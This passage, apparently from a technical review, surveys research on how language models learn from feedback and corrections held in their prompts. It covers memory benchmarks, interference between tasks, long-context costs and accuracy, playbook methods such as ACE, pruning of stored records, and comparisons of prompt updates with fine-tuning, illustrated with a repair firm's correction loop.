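*MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports much less encouraging results. It combines 11 public datasets in English and Chinese, with tasks that include drafting court judgments, proposing research ideas, writing stories and recalling details from long conversations. The researchers took up to 250 cases from each dataset, used four fifths of them to build a store of feedback, and tested the systems on the rest.

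The feedback resembles an expert's comments more than StreamBench's does. For most tasks, a second model, Qwen3-32B, played the user. It received the reference answer or the grading criteria, criticized the response and continued the conversation for up to three turns. The system stored these conversations. For the recall tasks, the feedback depended on simple scores.

In a check on 200 cases, people found the simulated comments at least as human-like as comments by human annotators, but this doesn't show that the simulated comments contained a lesson for later cases.

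The main experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Ai and colleagues tested it without memory, with simple search, and with each of three dedicated memory systems. A-Mem turns each message into a linked note, Mem0 extracts facts and decides which to add, update or delete, and MemoryOS moves material between short-term and long-term storage. The scores below are rescaled within each dataset to run from 0 to 100, so the differences mean more than the absolute levels.

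| System | General tasks | Academic tasks | Legal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 65.2 | 71.5 | 46.4 |
| Embedding search over whole conversations | 65.8 | 71.9 | 48.1 |
| Keyword search over single messages | 57.2 | 69.3 | 50.1 |
| A-Mem | 62.4 | 71.1 | 46.8 |
| Mem0 | not finished | 69.7 | 44.5 |
| MemoryOS | 58.9 | 62.1 | 42.9 |

The three dedicated memory systems beat the plain model in only 3 of 19 comparisons across Ai and colleagues' groupings by subject and by length of text, although they write that systems with memory mostly beat it. Simple search did better, but its gains were small. Scores also fluctuated as feedback accumulated, especially on academic and legal tasks, whereas a working feedback loop should raise them fairly steadily.

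Even the largest gain in the table, from keyword search on legal tasks, may come from the model picking up legal phrasing in the stored conversations without getting better at legal work. Much of the gain came from two datasets scored by how many words a response shares with a reference answer. When drafting court judgments, the same system was slightly less accurate than the plain model on all six measures, which covered charges, statutes, prison terms and fines.

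The systems were also sometimes too slow to be practical. MemoryOS usually took 15 to 21 seconds to store each case, compared with about half a second or less for simple search. Mem0 slowed down so much while storing scripts from a television series that a single entry eventually took more than 20 minutes, and the researchers stopped the run.

Ai and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B on the same cases that had produced the feedback, with that feedback in the store. The best of five memory methods beat the plain model by only about one point on legal tasks and half a point or less elsewhere. This suggests a more basic problem than failing to carry lessons from one case to another, because a system that can't use stored feedback on the original case is unlikely to use it on a new one.

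Perhaps the comments themselves weren't very useful. In a separate test, the model answered each question again with the full conversation still in its prompt, and its average score on creative writing rose from 5.3 to 6.7 out of 10. But in the main experiment, the plain model also scored 6.7 on a sample of these tasks without any feedback, so the first answers in the separate test may have been unusually poor.

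Larger models did somewhat better. With Qwen3-32B, keyword search over whole conversations raised scores by 2.7 points on general tasks, 0.9 on academic tasks and 2.4 on legal tasks. With the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.2, the best search method raised scores on legal tasks by 4.7 points. Ai and colleagues did not test a leading commercial model, which might benefit more from the same comments.

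### Several tasks in one prompt

When a stream mixes different kinds of work, the examples for one task can also interfere with another. Li and colleagues, whose measure of forgetting came up earlier, analyze this with a simplified form of attention that gives every earlier example the same weight. Suppose each task t has its own rule y = wₜx. With many examples of each task and standardized inputs, the interference adds this much error on the latest task:

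extra error = ((w₁ + … + wₜ)/t − wₜ)²

If the first rule is y = 3x and the second is y = −x, the model applies their average, y = x. The extra error on the second task is (1 − (−1))² = 4. More examples of both tasks won't reduce it, because the average stays the same. The model gives weight to the wrong examples, even though all of them are still in the prompt.

Real attention can be more selective, but a small language model showed a similar problem. Li and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct examples of judging film reviews, followed by examples of sorting news stories, and then tested it on film reviews again. With one example of each task, accuracy on the reviews fell from 93.4% to 47.2%. With 19 examples of each, it still fell from 92.2% to 53.6%. Some of the drop may have come from the model answering with a news topic instead of a sentiment. The researchers did not test a large model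 this way.

*In-Context Learning can Perform Continual Learning Like Humans* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports much better retention under different conditions. Its tasks were Markov chains, random sequences in which the probability of the next symbol depends only on the current one. The model had to work out those probabilities from the sequence. Prior knowledge was no help, as with the nonsense syllables in early studies of human memory.

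The experiment compared three practice schedules. In single practice, the prompt contained one block of 100 steps from the target sequence. In massed practice, it contained 500 steps in a row. In distributed practice, it contained the same 500 steps as five blocks of 100, with other sequences in between. The prompt then continued with up to 700 steps of another sequence before the test. A score of 1 meant that the model's predictions matched the true probabilities, and 0 meant they were no better than treating every symbol as equally likely.

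With single and massed practice, scores dropped sharply as soon as the other sequence began. Distributed practice prevented most of this drop. With practice blocks 200 steps apart, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 0.78 on the harder, eight-symbol chains right after practice and 0.79 after 600 steps of distraction. Across the language models, average retention was best when the gap between blocks was 100 to 400 steps.

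This resembles the spacing effect in people, who remember material better when they spread out their study, but the cause may be different. In distributed practice, the target sequence comes back after an interruption four times before the test. In massed practice it never does, so the prompt contains no evidence that the sequence will return.

The effect of the labels fits this explanation. In the main runs, each block began with a label stating whether it was the target task or a distraction. Removing the labels lowered retention for every model and schedule, especially with distributed practice. The labels may have helped the model find the right blocks.

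Kang and colleagues also report that the language models retained more than networks that learned by changing their weights. However, those networks were tiny and started from scratch, so we can infer little from this result about fine-tuning a language model. The language models were small as well. Kang and colleagues call one of them DeepSeek-R1, but their reference list links to a DeepSeek coding model with 7 billion parameters.

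If the repair firm's prompt contains corrections about both repair reports and invoices, the firm should label each correction with the kind of case it belongs to, which is an easy precaution for a correction loop. The gap of 100 to 400 steps is much less useful, because it comes from experiments with random symbols and may not apply to written corrections.

### Which streams improved

The streams in which similar cases kept recurring improved most. Wu and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, a stronger model, and its gains varied widely between tasks. The table compares its accuracy in percent with how similar the cases were.

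| Dataset | What recurred | No examples | Fixed examples | Stored correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | 49 diagnoses, with 36 patients each | 70.6 | 83.5 | 92.0 |
| BIRD | 11 databases, with about 140 questions each on average | 34.4 | 36.3 | 42.6 |
| ToolBench | 50 software tools, with 15 requests each | 72.4 | 71.5 | 76.3 |
| HotpotQA | Little, since each question came with its own documents | 65.5 | 66.9 | 67.0 |

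By the end of the diagnosis stream, the store probably held dozens of solved cases for most diseases. On HotpotQA, the answer to one question rarely helps with the next, and the stored answers worked no better than fixed examples. Many of the tasks in *MemoryBench* are similar. For example, a comment that one story needs a stronger ending doesn't help much with a story about something else.

With only right-or-wrong feedback, recurrence wasn't enough by itself, and the store also needed to contain correct answers. Every method was tested on the same patients in the diagnosis stream, but the three smaller models gained only about one point on average from MemPrompt, which stored their wrong answers. Gemini 1.0 Pro fell from 50.6% to 43.6%.

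Retrieval also had to find the relevant material, but how much it helped depended on what was stored. It made a large difference in the original MemPrompt experiment, where the feedback explained what users meant. In StreamBench, when both methods kept wrong answers, retrieval was not consistently better than showing the latest cases.

*In-context Continual Learning Assisted by an External Continual Learner* (2024) tested a task where the number of categories keeps growing. A separate learner picked the most likely categories for each case, and the prompt contained summaries of only those. This clearly beat putting every summary in the prompt, even with Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose context window could hold two million tokens.

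The repair firm's loop would have most of these advantages. Boilers break down in similar ways every winter, the dispatcher names the right crew when the model picks the wrong one, and the store can include reports that the model routed correctly. On this evidence, I would expect the routing to improve, although none of these experiments tested all of these advantages together with a current model and a human expert. The StreamBench and *MemoryBench* streams also didn't include a rule change like the one for thermostats.

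## Tests of long, crowded and outdated prompts

Most of the StreamBench tests put only 16 past cases in the prompt. A simpler loop would add every correction and never remove any. That works for a while, but the prompt keeps getting longer and more expensive, and some of its corrections will eventually be wrong.

### How fast a prompt fills up

The air-conditioning experiment gives a sense of the numbers. Assume that each case contains 36 hours of readings from nine sensors, and that each reading takes five tokens. Then:

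one case = 36 × 9 × 5 = 1,620 tokens

20 days of hourly cases = 480 × 1,620 = 777,600 tokens

GPT-4o, the stronger model in that experiment, has a window of 128,000 tokens, which holds 79 such cases, or a little over three days' worth. *The Position Curse* (2026) gives GPT-5.5's window as 1,050,000 tokens, which would hold 27 days' worth.

But most of those tokens are repeats. Each case shares 35 of its 36 hours with the one before, so the 480 cases cover only 515 different hours. Listing each hour once takes 515 × 45 = 23,175 tokens. Adding ten tokens per case for the model's answer and the correct one brings the total to about 28,000.

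Summarizing each case in 60 tokens would shorten the prompt about as much as removing the repeats, leaving 28,800 tokens. Retrieving only the 16 most similar cases would too, leaving 25,920. But removing the repeats loses no information, while summaries drop detail and retrieval leaves out 464 cases. The repair firm's reports don't overlap, so it has no repeats to remove. It also has less need to shorten its prompt, because 480 corrections of 80 tokens each take up only 38,400 tokens.

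### What a long prompt costs

In standard attention, the model compares each token with every token before it, so a prompt of n tokens needs about n²/2 comparisons. The 777,600-token prompt is 28 times as long as the version without repeats but needs about 770 times as many comparisons. The rest of the model's work grows only in proportion to the prompt's length.

Memory is the other cost. The key-value cache, the model's record of the tokens it has read, takes up this much space:

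bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, this is 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token. A full 128,000-token window therefore needs about 17 gigabytes, roughly as much as the model's weights. A model of the same shape with a longer window would need 102 gigabytes for the air-conditioning cases.

Prompt caching avoids much of the repeated work. A token's entry in the key-value cache depends only on that token and the ones before it, so if a new prompt starts with the same text as an earlier one, the provider can reuse the stored entries and process only the rest. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran their playbook method, ACE (Agentic Context Engineering), on GPT-5.1, 91.8% of the input tokens came from the cache. This cut the input bill by 82.6%, which implies that a cached token costs a tenth of the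 normal price. But this saving is relative to paying full price for the same long prompts. The playbook roughly doubled the input per task, and an agent without one could use caching too.

Caching matters even more for a loop that resends its whole store with every case. Over 480 air-conditioning cases, such a loop sends 1,620 × (1 + 2 + … + 480), or about 187 million tokens. If cached tokens are billed at a tenth of the normal price, the bill falls to the equivalent of about 19 million full-price tokens, provided the cache lasts the hour between cases.

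Caching saves the most computation when new corrections are added at the end of the prompt. If someone deletes an old correction, the model has to reprocess everything after it. Retrieval also limits what can be reused, because it brings in different examples each time. Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, propose combining a large cached block of fixed examples with a few that resemble the new case. They report better results than with random examples alone, for little extra computation.

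### Do hundreds of examples help?

GPT-3's context window was too small to test prompts with very many examples. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) was one of the first studies to test them with longer windows. According to *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025), that study and others found that hundreds or even thousands of examples could give much better results than a few. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) reviews the same work and points out that the longest prompt wasn't always the best.

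Later results are mixed. In *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025), going from 8 examples to 400 lowered accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition-level math problems, from 86.3% to 82.3%. Accuracy barely changed on grade-school math (94.5% and 95.1%) or, with 250 examples, on a hard science test (57.1% and 56.7%). The longer prompts led to more formatting errors in the answers. The paper argues that using many examples suits specific tasks better than general ones that models have already learned in training. Applying the repair firm's custom is a specific task of this kind.

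*Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) found that adding examples raised accuracy up to a point and then lowered it, with a sharp drop beyond 900 examples. The 14-billion-parameter model handled large numbers of examples better than the 7-billion-parameter one, so accuracy might peak later, or not at all, with a stronger model.

Results from newer models seem to support this, at least on classification. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on prompts of 8,000 to a million tokens. In one test, models had to label a new case after reading a prompt full of labeled examples. GPT-5.2 scored 98.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 98.3, averaged over all lengths with more weight on the longest. Other models did far worse, partly because the test shortened the prompt for models with smaller context windows. The two high scores show that a million tokens of examples did these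 models little harm, but they don't show how much the extra examples helped.

The same models did much worse when they had to find particular passages. GPT-5.2's retrieval score fell from 88.2 for lengths up to 128,000 tokens to 47.3 for lengths up to a million, and its score for finding the documents that answer a question fell from 74.9 to 30.5. Classification is probably easier because the prompt contains many examples of each label, so the model can miss most of them and still answer correctly. A correction store has both topics with many examples and topics with few. For example, the firm may have 50 corrections about boilers and only one about the lift.

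### Learning a pattern from a long record

The model has to infer some lessons from many corrections, because no single correction contains them. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) calls this pattern learning and separates it from recall, where the answer is somewhere in the prompt, and from state tracking, where the model has to follow a series of changes. In one pattern-learning task, the model sees how an invented conference chair ranked earlier papers and then has to rank new ones the same way. In another, it has to predict a chess player's next move from that player's past games.

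As prompts grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, pattern-learning scores tended to rise at first and then fall, even though more observations should make such tasks easier. Recall stayed fairly steady. At 512,000 tokens, the leading models in the test, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, had close to perfect recall, but many barely beat naive baselines on pattern learning, especially at forecasting. Some of those low scores may reflect the difficulty of predicting market movements from any record rather than poor learning.

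Among the open models in the test, reasoning models often did worse than the base models they came from, and raising their reasoning limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens brought no clear gain. In one market task, the answer in two examples matched the last number in the input. GPT-OSS-120B used this match as its rule and did not use the rest of the record.

*ATLAS* and *LEAPS* are compatible, because a model can classify a new case by copying the label of similar cases, but it can't copy a chess player's style from a single similar position. If the firm's dispatcher follows clear customs, a long list of corrections may work well. If the dispatcher weighs several things at once, such as urgency, distance and which crew is less busy, the model may fail to work out how, however many corrections it has. In that case, writing the rule down would help more than adding another hundred examples.

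### Length and position

Long prompts can reduce a model's accuracy even when it finds all the information it needs. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put the information for a problem at the start of the prompt, the question at the end and irrelevant text in between. With prompts of 30,000 tokens, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 could recite the information and question word for word for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice exam questions, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also dropped when the filler was only blank spaces, and even when the researchers blocked the model from attending to the filler.

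Stronger models from the same period gave less consistent results. With 30,000 spaces in the prompt, GPT-4o lost 7 points on grade-school math and 1 on the exam questions. Claude 3.5 lost 6 points on the math and 68 on the exam questions, while Gemini gained 6 on the math and lost 4 on the exam questions. The researchers suggest having the model copy out the relevant information, then answer from a new, short prompt. This improved GPT-4o's results on a long-prompt benchmark by up to 4%. A correction loop could do the same by asking the model which corrections apply before asking for an answer.

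A model's accuracy also depends on where a correction sits in the prompt. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses from a fixed set of answers, on prompts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. All three were least accurate when the key sentence was near the middle. Much older models showed the same pattern, so newer training hasn't removed it. Sorting corrections by date could therefore lead a model to neglect those in the middle of the list, although their age is no reason to give them less weight.

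*CL-bench* (2026) tests whether models can learn new knowledge from a prompt and apply it. Most models solved about 25% to 35% of the tasks with contexts under 4,000 tokens, but only 5% to 10% with contexts over 32,000. GPT-5.1 did best on the longer contexts, solving 16.2%. Longer contexts also contain more to learn, so length alone may not explain the drop.

Examples can cause yet another problem if they are long. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, gave the 8-billion-parameter Ministral 3 solved problems before asking it to solve new ones from MATH500:

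| Examples in the prompt | Average prompt length (tokens) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 87.5% |
| Three random | 3,859 | 68.1% |
| One retrieved | 3,807 | 68.5% |
| Three retrieved | 11,112 | 26.5% |

With three retrieved examples, 64.3% of the model's answers matched the answer to one of the examples, which suggests that the model was often solving the wrong problem. The examples were long because they came from problems the model sometimes failed, and those needed longer solutions. A store of corrections would have the same bias toward hard cases.

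To separate the effect of prompt length from that of example quality, the team also gave models a reworded version of each test problem with its solution, which is about as good as an example can be. One copy helped a lot and a few more helped further, but with enough copies, accuracy fell below the score with no examples. The main experiments used models of around 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may tolerate more repetition.

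### Ways of making room

The easiest way to shorten a prompt is to drop the oldest corrections. *LOCA-bench* (2026), a test for agents whose prompts keep growing, includes rule-based pruning of this kind among its strategies. Dropping old corrections works well when they concern a rule that changes often. But if the firm keeps only three months of corrections, its January corrections about frozen pipes will be gone by the next winter, the same problem that TabPFN had with returning patterns. Each removal also spoils the prompt cache, so removing corrections in batches is cheaper than removing them one at a time.

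Retrieval keeps the old lessons, but any that the search misses don't reach the model. Retrieval also loses overall patterns, such as how often each crew gets a job.

*LOCA-bench* also lets agents write memory files outside the prompt and read them when needed, or process data with code so that only the final result enters the prompt. Using code would suit the air-conditioning case well, because a short program can find every hour with low airflow and high compressor power without the model reading 777,600 tokens.

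Summaries save the most space, but the writer must decide what to leave out before knowing what future cases will need. In *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet*, a model condensed hundreds of examples into a short guide. On the three tests above, the guide worked better than the full set of examples but no better than eight examples.

ACE, the playbook method, is designed to keep the detail by adding and updating separate entries. The model marks which entries helped with a task and which misled it, and it can go over its lessons up to five times before they enter the playbook. Software then compares embeddings to merge near-duplicate entries, either after every update or only when the context window is full.

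Entry-by-entry editing is meant to prevent what Zhang, Hu and colleagues call context collapse, the sudden loss of most of a model's notes in a full rewrite. Besides the single run described earlier, they tested it more broadly on AppWorld, a benchmark where agents complete tasks in simulated apps. DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 53.3 without a playbook, 56.9 with ACE but no entry-by-entry updates, and 70.3 with full ACE, so most of the gain depended on how the playbook was updated. Full rewrites can also be slow and expensive. On a task of labeling terms in financial reports, the method whose notes had collapsed took 18 hours and cost $17.70, compared with an hour and a half and $2.90 for ACE.

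The team also compared a playbook with raw examples, using as many training examples as would fit in DeepSeek-V3.1's window:

| Prompt | Labeling financial terms | Financial calculations |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 70.7% | 67.5% |
| As many examples as fit | 72.3% | 67.0% |
| ACE playbook | 78.3% | 85.5% |

With GPT-5.1, ACE raised the scores from 73.5% to 81.0% and from 73.0% to 84.5%, so the method helps some stronger models too.

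ACE does less for small models. Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran it on three models of about 8 billion parameters and five kinds of task, including AppWorld. Compared with the same prompt before any lessons were added, the playbook raised the score in 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task and lowered it in 7. The changes ranged from a gain of 4.7 points to a loss of 7.3.

ACE and two similar methods tended to help more when a model's failures resembled each other. The researchers had another model describe the cause of each failure, then estimated how many distinct causes there were. The correlation between this number and the gain was −0.5, though for ACE alone it wasn't statistically significant. The lessons stayed about as varied from round to round, so the models apparently weren't merging them into general principles.

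Even with larger Qwen3 models, of up to 235 billion parameters, the two other methods gave no dependable gain on math or multi-document questions. The team didn't test ACE at that size. Some of the gains they found came from better formatting. With one of the methods, Gemma 4 gained 6.1 points on math, but only 1.5 when a second model extracted its answers regardless of format.

A playbook suits the repair firm because many of its errors have one cause, the boiler custom. It would probably help less at a firm whose model makes a different mistake every day.

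### Copying flawed records

An expert may check only some of the model's answers, and a loop that stores the rest will store mistakes. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of this on three agents based on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about health records, one planned a car's path and one identified attacks on a network. Each started with 100 to 180 stored cases and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks, retrieving between one and four cases for each.

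| What the agent added to its store | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every answer | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Answers a model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Answers that matched the known right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Agents that stored every answer did worse than agents that stored nothing. When a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent's answer usually resembled the stored answer too. This also happened with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. If the stored answer was wrong, the agent could repeat the mistake and save it again, and then it had two bad records to copy from in later tasks.

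To measure the damage, the team replaced the answers in the driving agent's retrieved records with correct ones, which is close to what an expert's corrections would do. Performance improved right away. The performance gap between flawed and corrected records grew over the run when the agent stored every answer, but gradually closed when it stored only good ones.

The last row of the table shows results for a simulated human reviewer who never makes mistakes. Real experts make mistakes, and these would spread in the same way, though a few may not matter much. In a test on the financial labeling task, Zhang, Hu and colleagues deliberately had ACE write harmful lessons. With one harmful round in five, accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 76.1%. When every round was harmful, it fell to 66.7%, below the 70.7% that DeepSeek-V3.1 scored without a playbook.

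Missing feedback did nearly as much harm. When ACE learned from the same financial task as it went along, it scored 76.7% if it had the right answers but only 67.3% if it had to draw lessons from its own unchecked work. On AppWorld, where an agent can see whether its code ran, ACE did well without the right answers. Expert corrections are therefore most useful on tasks where nothing else reveals a mistake.

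### Deleting what no longer helps

Xiong and colleagues also tested rules for deleting records. One removes records that the agent has rarely retrieved in a recent period. Another looks at results, and deletes a record if

times used > n, and average score of the answers it was used for ≤ β

where n and β are limits set in advance. With reliable scores, this second rule raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% on health records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. Using both rules together on health records gave 42.9% and cut the store from 1,012 records to 248. But when a model did the scoring, the second rule lowered accuracy on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%, because an unreliable judge can delete good records.

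This rule would eventually remove the firm's outdated thermostat correction, but slowly. Suppose the correction led to 20 right answers before the electricians took over in June, and a wrong one every time after that. With β at 0.5, the firm would have to misroute 20 thermostat reports before the average fell to the limit. The learner that weighed all its sensor alarms equally had the same problem. If the rule counted only the last five uses, three mistakes would be enough, but it could then delete a useful record after a short run of bad luck.

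The team tested a changing stream by sorting tasks into three groups and presenting one group after another. The agents with managed stores performed well. But only the topics changed, and the old answers remained correct, as in the StreamBench test with grouped databases.

ACE doesn't protect strongly against outdated lessons either. As Zhang, Xu and colleagues describe it, the method merges similar entries but doesn't actively delete old ones. They mention detecting contradictions and pruning outdated entries as possible additions. Merging could even make the problem worse, since the contradictory lessons "thermostats go to heating" and "thermostats go to electrical" are worded almost identically and may have very similar embeddings.

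The dispatcher can avoid most of this by replacing the old correction when adding the new one. Dating the corrections may also help, but none of these experiments measured how well a language model uses dates when a rule really changes. Telling the model to follow whichever correction comes last is riskier, because *The Position Curse* found that models have trouble locating the last few items in a list.

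### What longer windows can fix

Running out of room in the context window is mostly an engineering problem. Epoch AI, a research organization, estimated that context windows had been growing 30-fold a year. That pace hasn't continued in the leading commercial models. Claude Fable 5.2 has a one-million-token window, the same size as that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Epoch AI gave as its example of a long window. Cost is one likely reason, since Google DeepMind held back a 10-million-token version of Gemini 1.5 Pro because it was too expensive to run.

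A million tokens is plenty for short written corrections, but richer records need far more. Epoch AI estimates that a million tokens holds about half an hour of screenshots from someone working at a computer, and that 10 billion would hold eight months.

In October 2026, InfoQ's *Context Language Models* reported on a system from Meta, MIT and the University of Washington that edits its own context instead of relying on fixed rules for summarizing and retrieval. The researchers reported substantial gains in performance and efficiency. A model that does this well could ease the problems with length and position by keeping its working prompt short.

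Better editing would still require deciding what to keep without knowing which cases will come next. Neither better editing nor a longer window can supply information that nobody recorded. If two stored thermostat corrections disagree and neither is dated, the model can detect the conflict, but the dispatcher has to say which one is current.

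## Direct comparisons of prompt updates with weight updates

A firm deciding whether to train a model on its experts' corrections or put them in the prompt needs experiments in which the same model learns from the same data both ways. Only a handful of the experiments so far do this. Most are from 2026, and nearly all use small open models that researchers can retrain many times. Their results differ on which method works better, and depend a lot on what the researchers let each method keep from earlier stages.

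### Eight methods, one protocol

The broadest comparison is *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, led from UC Berkeley. The team took the small open model Qwen3-8B, turned its reasoning off, and tried eight ways of updating it:

| Method | What changes |
|---|---|
| GEPA | One prompt, rewritten as a whole |
| ACE | A playbook, edited entry by entry |
| SFT | The weights, by ordinary fine-tuning on right answers |
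| SDFT | The weights, with a pull toward the model's own earlier answers |
| GRPO | The weights, by reinforcing the better of several attempts |
| SDPO | The weights, by learning from pairs of better and worse attempts |
| Cartridges | A small trained add-on that the model loads before the prompt |
| In-place TTT | Some of the weights, adjusted for each input and then reset |

ACE came up in the previous section. GEPA tries the current prompt on practice cases, then uses a model to analyze the results and rewrite the prompt. It scores the rewrites on a small validation set and keeps the best ones for the next round.

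Training data arrives in stages, usually with 500 examples each. Most methods start each stage from where they finished the last one, and neither prompt method sees earlier data again. After every stage, the researchers test the system on all the stages, including those still to come. The formulas for forward and backward transfer given earlier turn this grid of scores into two numbers. Suppose a method gets these invented percentages:

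| Tested after | Tools | Finance | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| Tools stage | 60 | 32 | 38 |
| Finance stage | 55 | 70 | 41 |
| Biology stage | 52 | 35 | 65 |

forward transfer = ((32 − 30) + (41 − 40)) / 2 = 1.5

backward transfer = ((52 − 60) + (35 − 70)) / 2 = −21.5

Earlier stages barely helped with later ones, and later stages greatly reduced performance on earlier ones. But backward transfer can mislead on its own, because a method that learned nothing would have a perfect backward transfer of zero. This method still ends with an average of 50.7%, up from 40% before any updates.

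### A prompt that lost what it had gained

The test gave each method the same three kinds of task in the same order: calling software tools, answering questions about company finances, and answering biology questions. GEPA very quickly gained almost 40% on the finance task, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. ACE was slightly more stable, but it also improved and then dropped at the same point. SDFT was the only method that finished at or above the untrained model's score on all three tasks.

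Qwen3-8B can't have forgotten any finance, because its weights never changed. By the end, it was answering the finance questions with a prompt that GEPA had rewritten for biology, and nothing required GEPA to test whether the new prompt still worked for finance.

The scoring may have made the drop look worse. Each task requires its own answer format, such as a box around the number in finance or special tags around the letter in biology, and an answer in the wrong format scores zero. A prompt that tells the model to use tags could therefore ruin the finance score even if the model still gets the numbers right. The researchers chose this scoring to measure whether a method keeps old formats as well as old knowledge, but it is much easier to restore a lost format than a lost skill.

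### Would separate prompts have kept the old skills?

One fix is to save the finished prompt from each stage and use the one that matches the task. Since the weights and the prompt are unchanged, accuracy should be too, apart from randomness in the model's answers. In the invented example, the final scores would be 60, 70 and 65, and backward transfer would be zero by construction.

The system would have to recognize the task first. If it picks the right prompt with probability r, then

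accuracy = r × accuracy with the right prompt + (1 − r) × accuracy with a wrong one

With r = 0.95 and accuracies of 70% and 35%, the finance score would be 68.3%, so a few mix-ups would lower it only slightly. Tool calls, finance questions and biology questions look so different that a simple classifier could probably sort them almost perfectly. The repair firm could do the same with repair reports and invoices.

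The Berkeley team didn't test this, and no one else seems to have tested it directly. Their result is therefore good evidence that a single prompt retains several skills poorly when it is rewritten at each stage without going back to old cases, but weak evidence that prompts in general can't retain them.

With a separate prompt for each task, a new task would get no help from the old ones (no forward transfer) unless someone copied the useful lessons across. Weight updates can also be stored separately. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, trains a small set of extra weights (an adapter) while the original ones stay fixed, so a system could save one adapter per task. A fair comparison would allow separate storage for both prompts and weights.

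### Facts that change

In the next setting, the task stayed the same but some facts changed. The researchers compared four snapshots of Wikipedia, from November 2025 to February 2026, and collected facts that had changed from one to the next. They also collected facts that hadn't changed, and kept these out of the prompt and fine-tuning updates to see whether learning the new facts would make the model's answers about the unchanged ones worse. Scores ran from 0 to 1.

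GEPA scored highest on the changed facts, with 0.18 in the first period and 0.24 in the last, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell further, from about 0.30 to about 0.15. It also didn't learn the changed facts well, which makes some sense for a method that pulls the model back toward its own earlier answers.

Each of these scores is based on only 50 facts, so GEPA's loss amounts to about three questions and SDFT's to seven or eight. GEPA also tuned its prompt on a validation set containing changed facts, and the paper lists only one such set per period. If the reported scores come from that set, GEPA was tested on the same facts it used for tuning. The weight updates trained on 500 other changed facts per period, which don't supply the tested answers, since knowing one city's new mayor doesn't reveal who now runs another city.

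The researchers found that many of the Wikipedia edits changed only formatting or wording and contained no new fact to learn. They built a cleaner version of the test, which also gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. On this version, SDFT's earlier loss on unchanged facts disappeared, and neither SFT nor SDFT learned the new facts. Among the weight updates, only SDPO and GRPO learned much, both scoring about 0.22 on changed facts in the last period. The untrained model's score in the SDPO comparison was 0.17.

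A plausible cause of GEPA's loss on unchanged facts is that nothing in its practice data rewarded leaving them alone. A correction store with retrieval could avoid this. If a question is about a fact nobody has corrected, the search should return nothing, and the model would answer as it did before. MemPrompt used a similarity threshold for this purpose.

### A weak signal in company filings

In the hardest setting, the model read a company's annual report and predicted whether its stock would rise or fall over the next 30 days. Training went year by year from 2015 to 2020. The untrained model was right about 50% of the time, which is chance level.

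Neither prompt method, ACE or GEPA, learned anything that helped it predict later years, although ACE fit the past better. GRPO also did badly, because a noisy reward often reinforces the wrong answer. SDFT's accuracy rose to about 62% on future years but stayed around 50% on past years.

That 62% is probably less impressive than it sounds. Toward the end of the sequence only one future year is left, with 50 test filings. Chance alone would give a standard error of

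√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.07

so 62% is less than two standard errors above a coin flip. A model that leaned toward "up" could also beat 50% in a good year for stocks, with no insight into the filings at all.

GEPA's failure is more informative because it left text that people can read. Over the years it added generic advice on financial analysis that would fit any year. The researchers found that a much simpler rule, to read only certain sections of the report, was enough for a trading strategy that made money before the pandemic. GEPA didn't find that rule from the labels. An expert who knows which sections matter could have written it down in a minute, so corrections with reasons could beat automatic prompt rewriting by a lot here, it seems, but no one has tried them on this task.

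### Chains of tasks in a web app

Prompts did best in the final setting, where an agent had to complete chains of steps in a copy of a web app such as Gmail. Each step depended on the one before. For example, the agent might create a label, rename it and then apply the renamed label to a particular email. A program checked the state of the app after each step, and a chain counted as a success only if every step worked.

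An ACE playbook raised the larger Qwen-32B's success rate at every chain length, with the largest gain on three-step chains, from 32.4% to 46.5%. Ordinary fine-tuning also helped Qwen-8B at every length. The untrained Qwen-8B completed no chain longer than one step, but fine-tuning raised its success rate to 40.0% on three-step chains and 6.7% on ten-step chains.

This doesn't settle which kind of update is better, because the models and the training data differed. Qwen-8B learned from successful runs by a stronger agent, while Qwen-32B learned from its own attempts. The ACE runs also used only 25 to 30 chains, with none held out for testing, so some of the improvement may come from having seen the same chains before. Still, the result conflicts somewhat with the paper's general conclusion that prompt-based methods aren't enough, because a playbook worked when the lessons were about how to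 operate an app and stayed true from one chain to the next.

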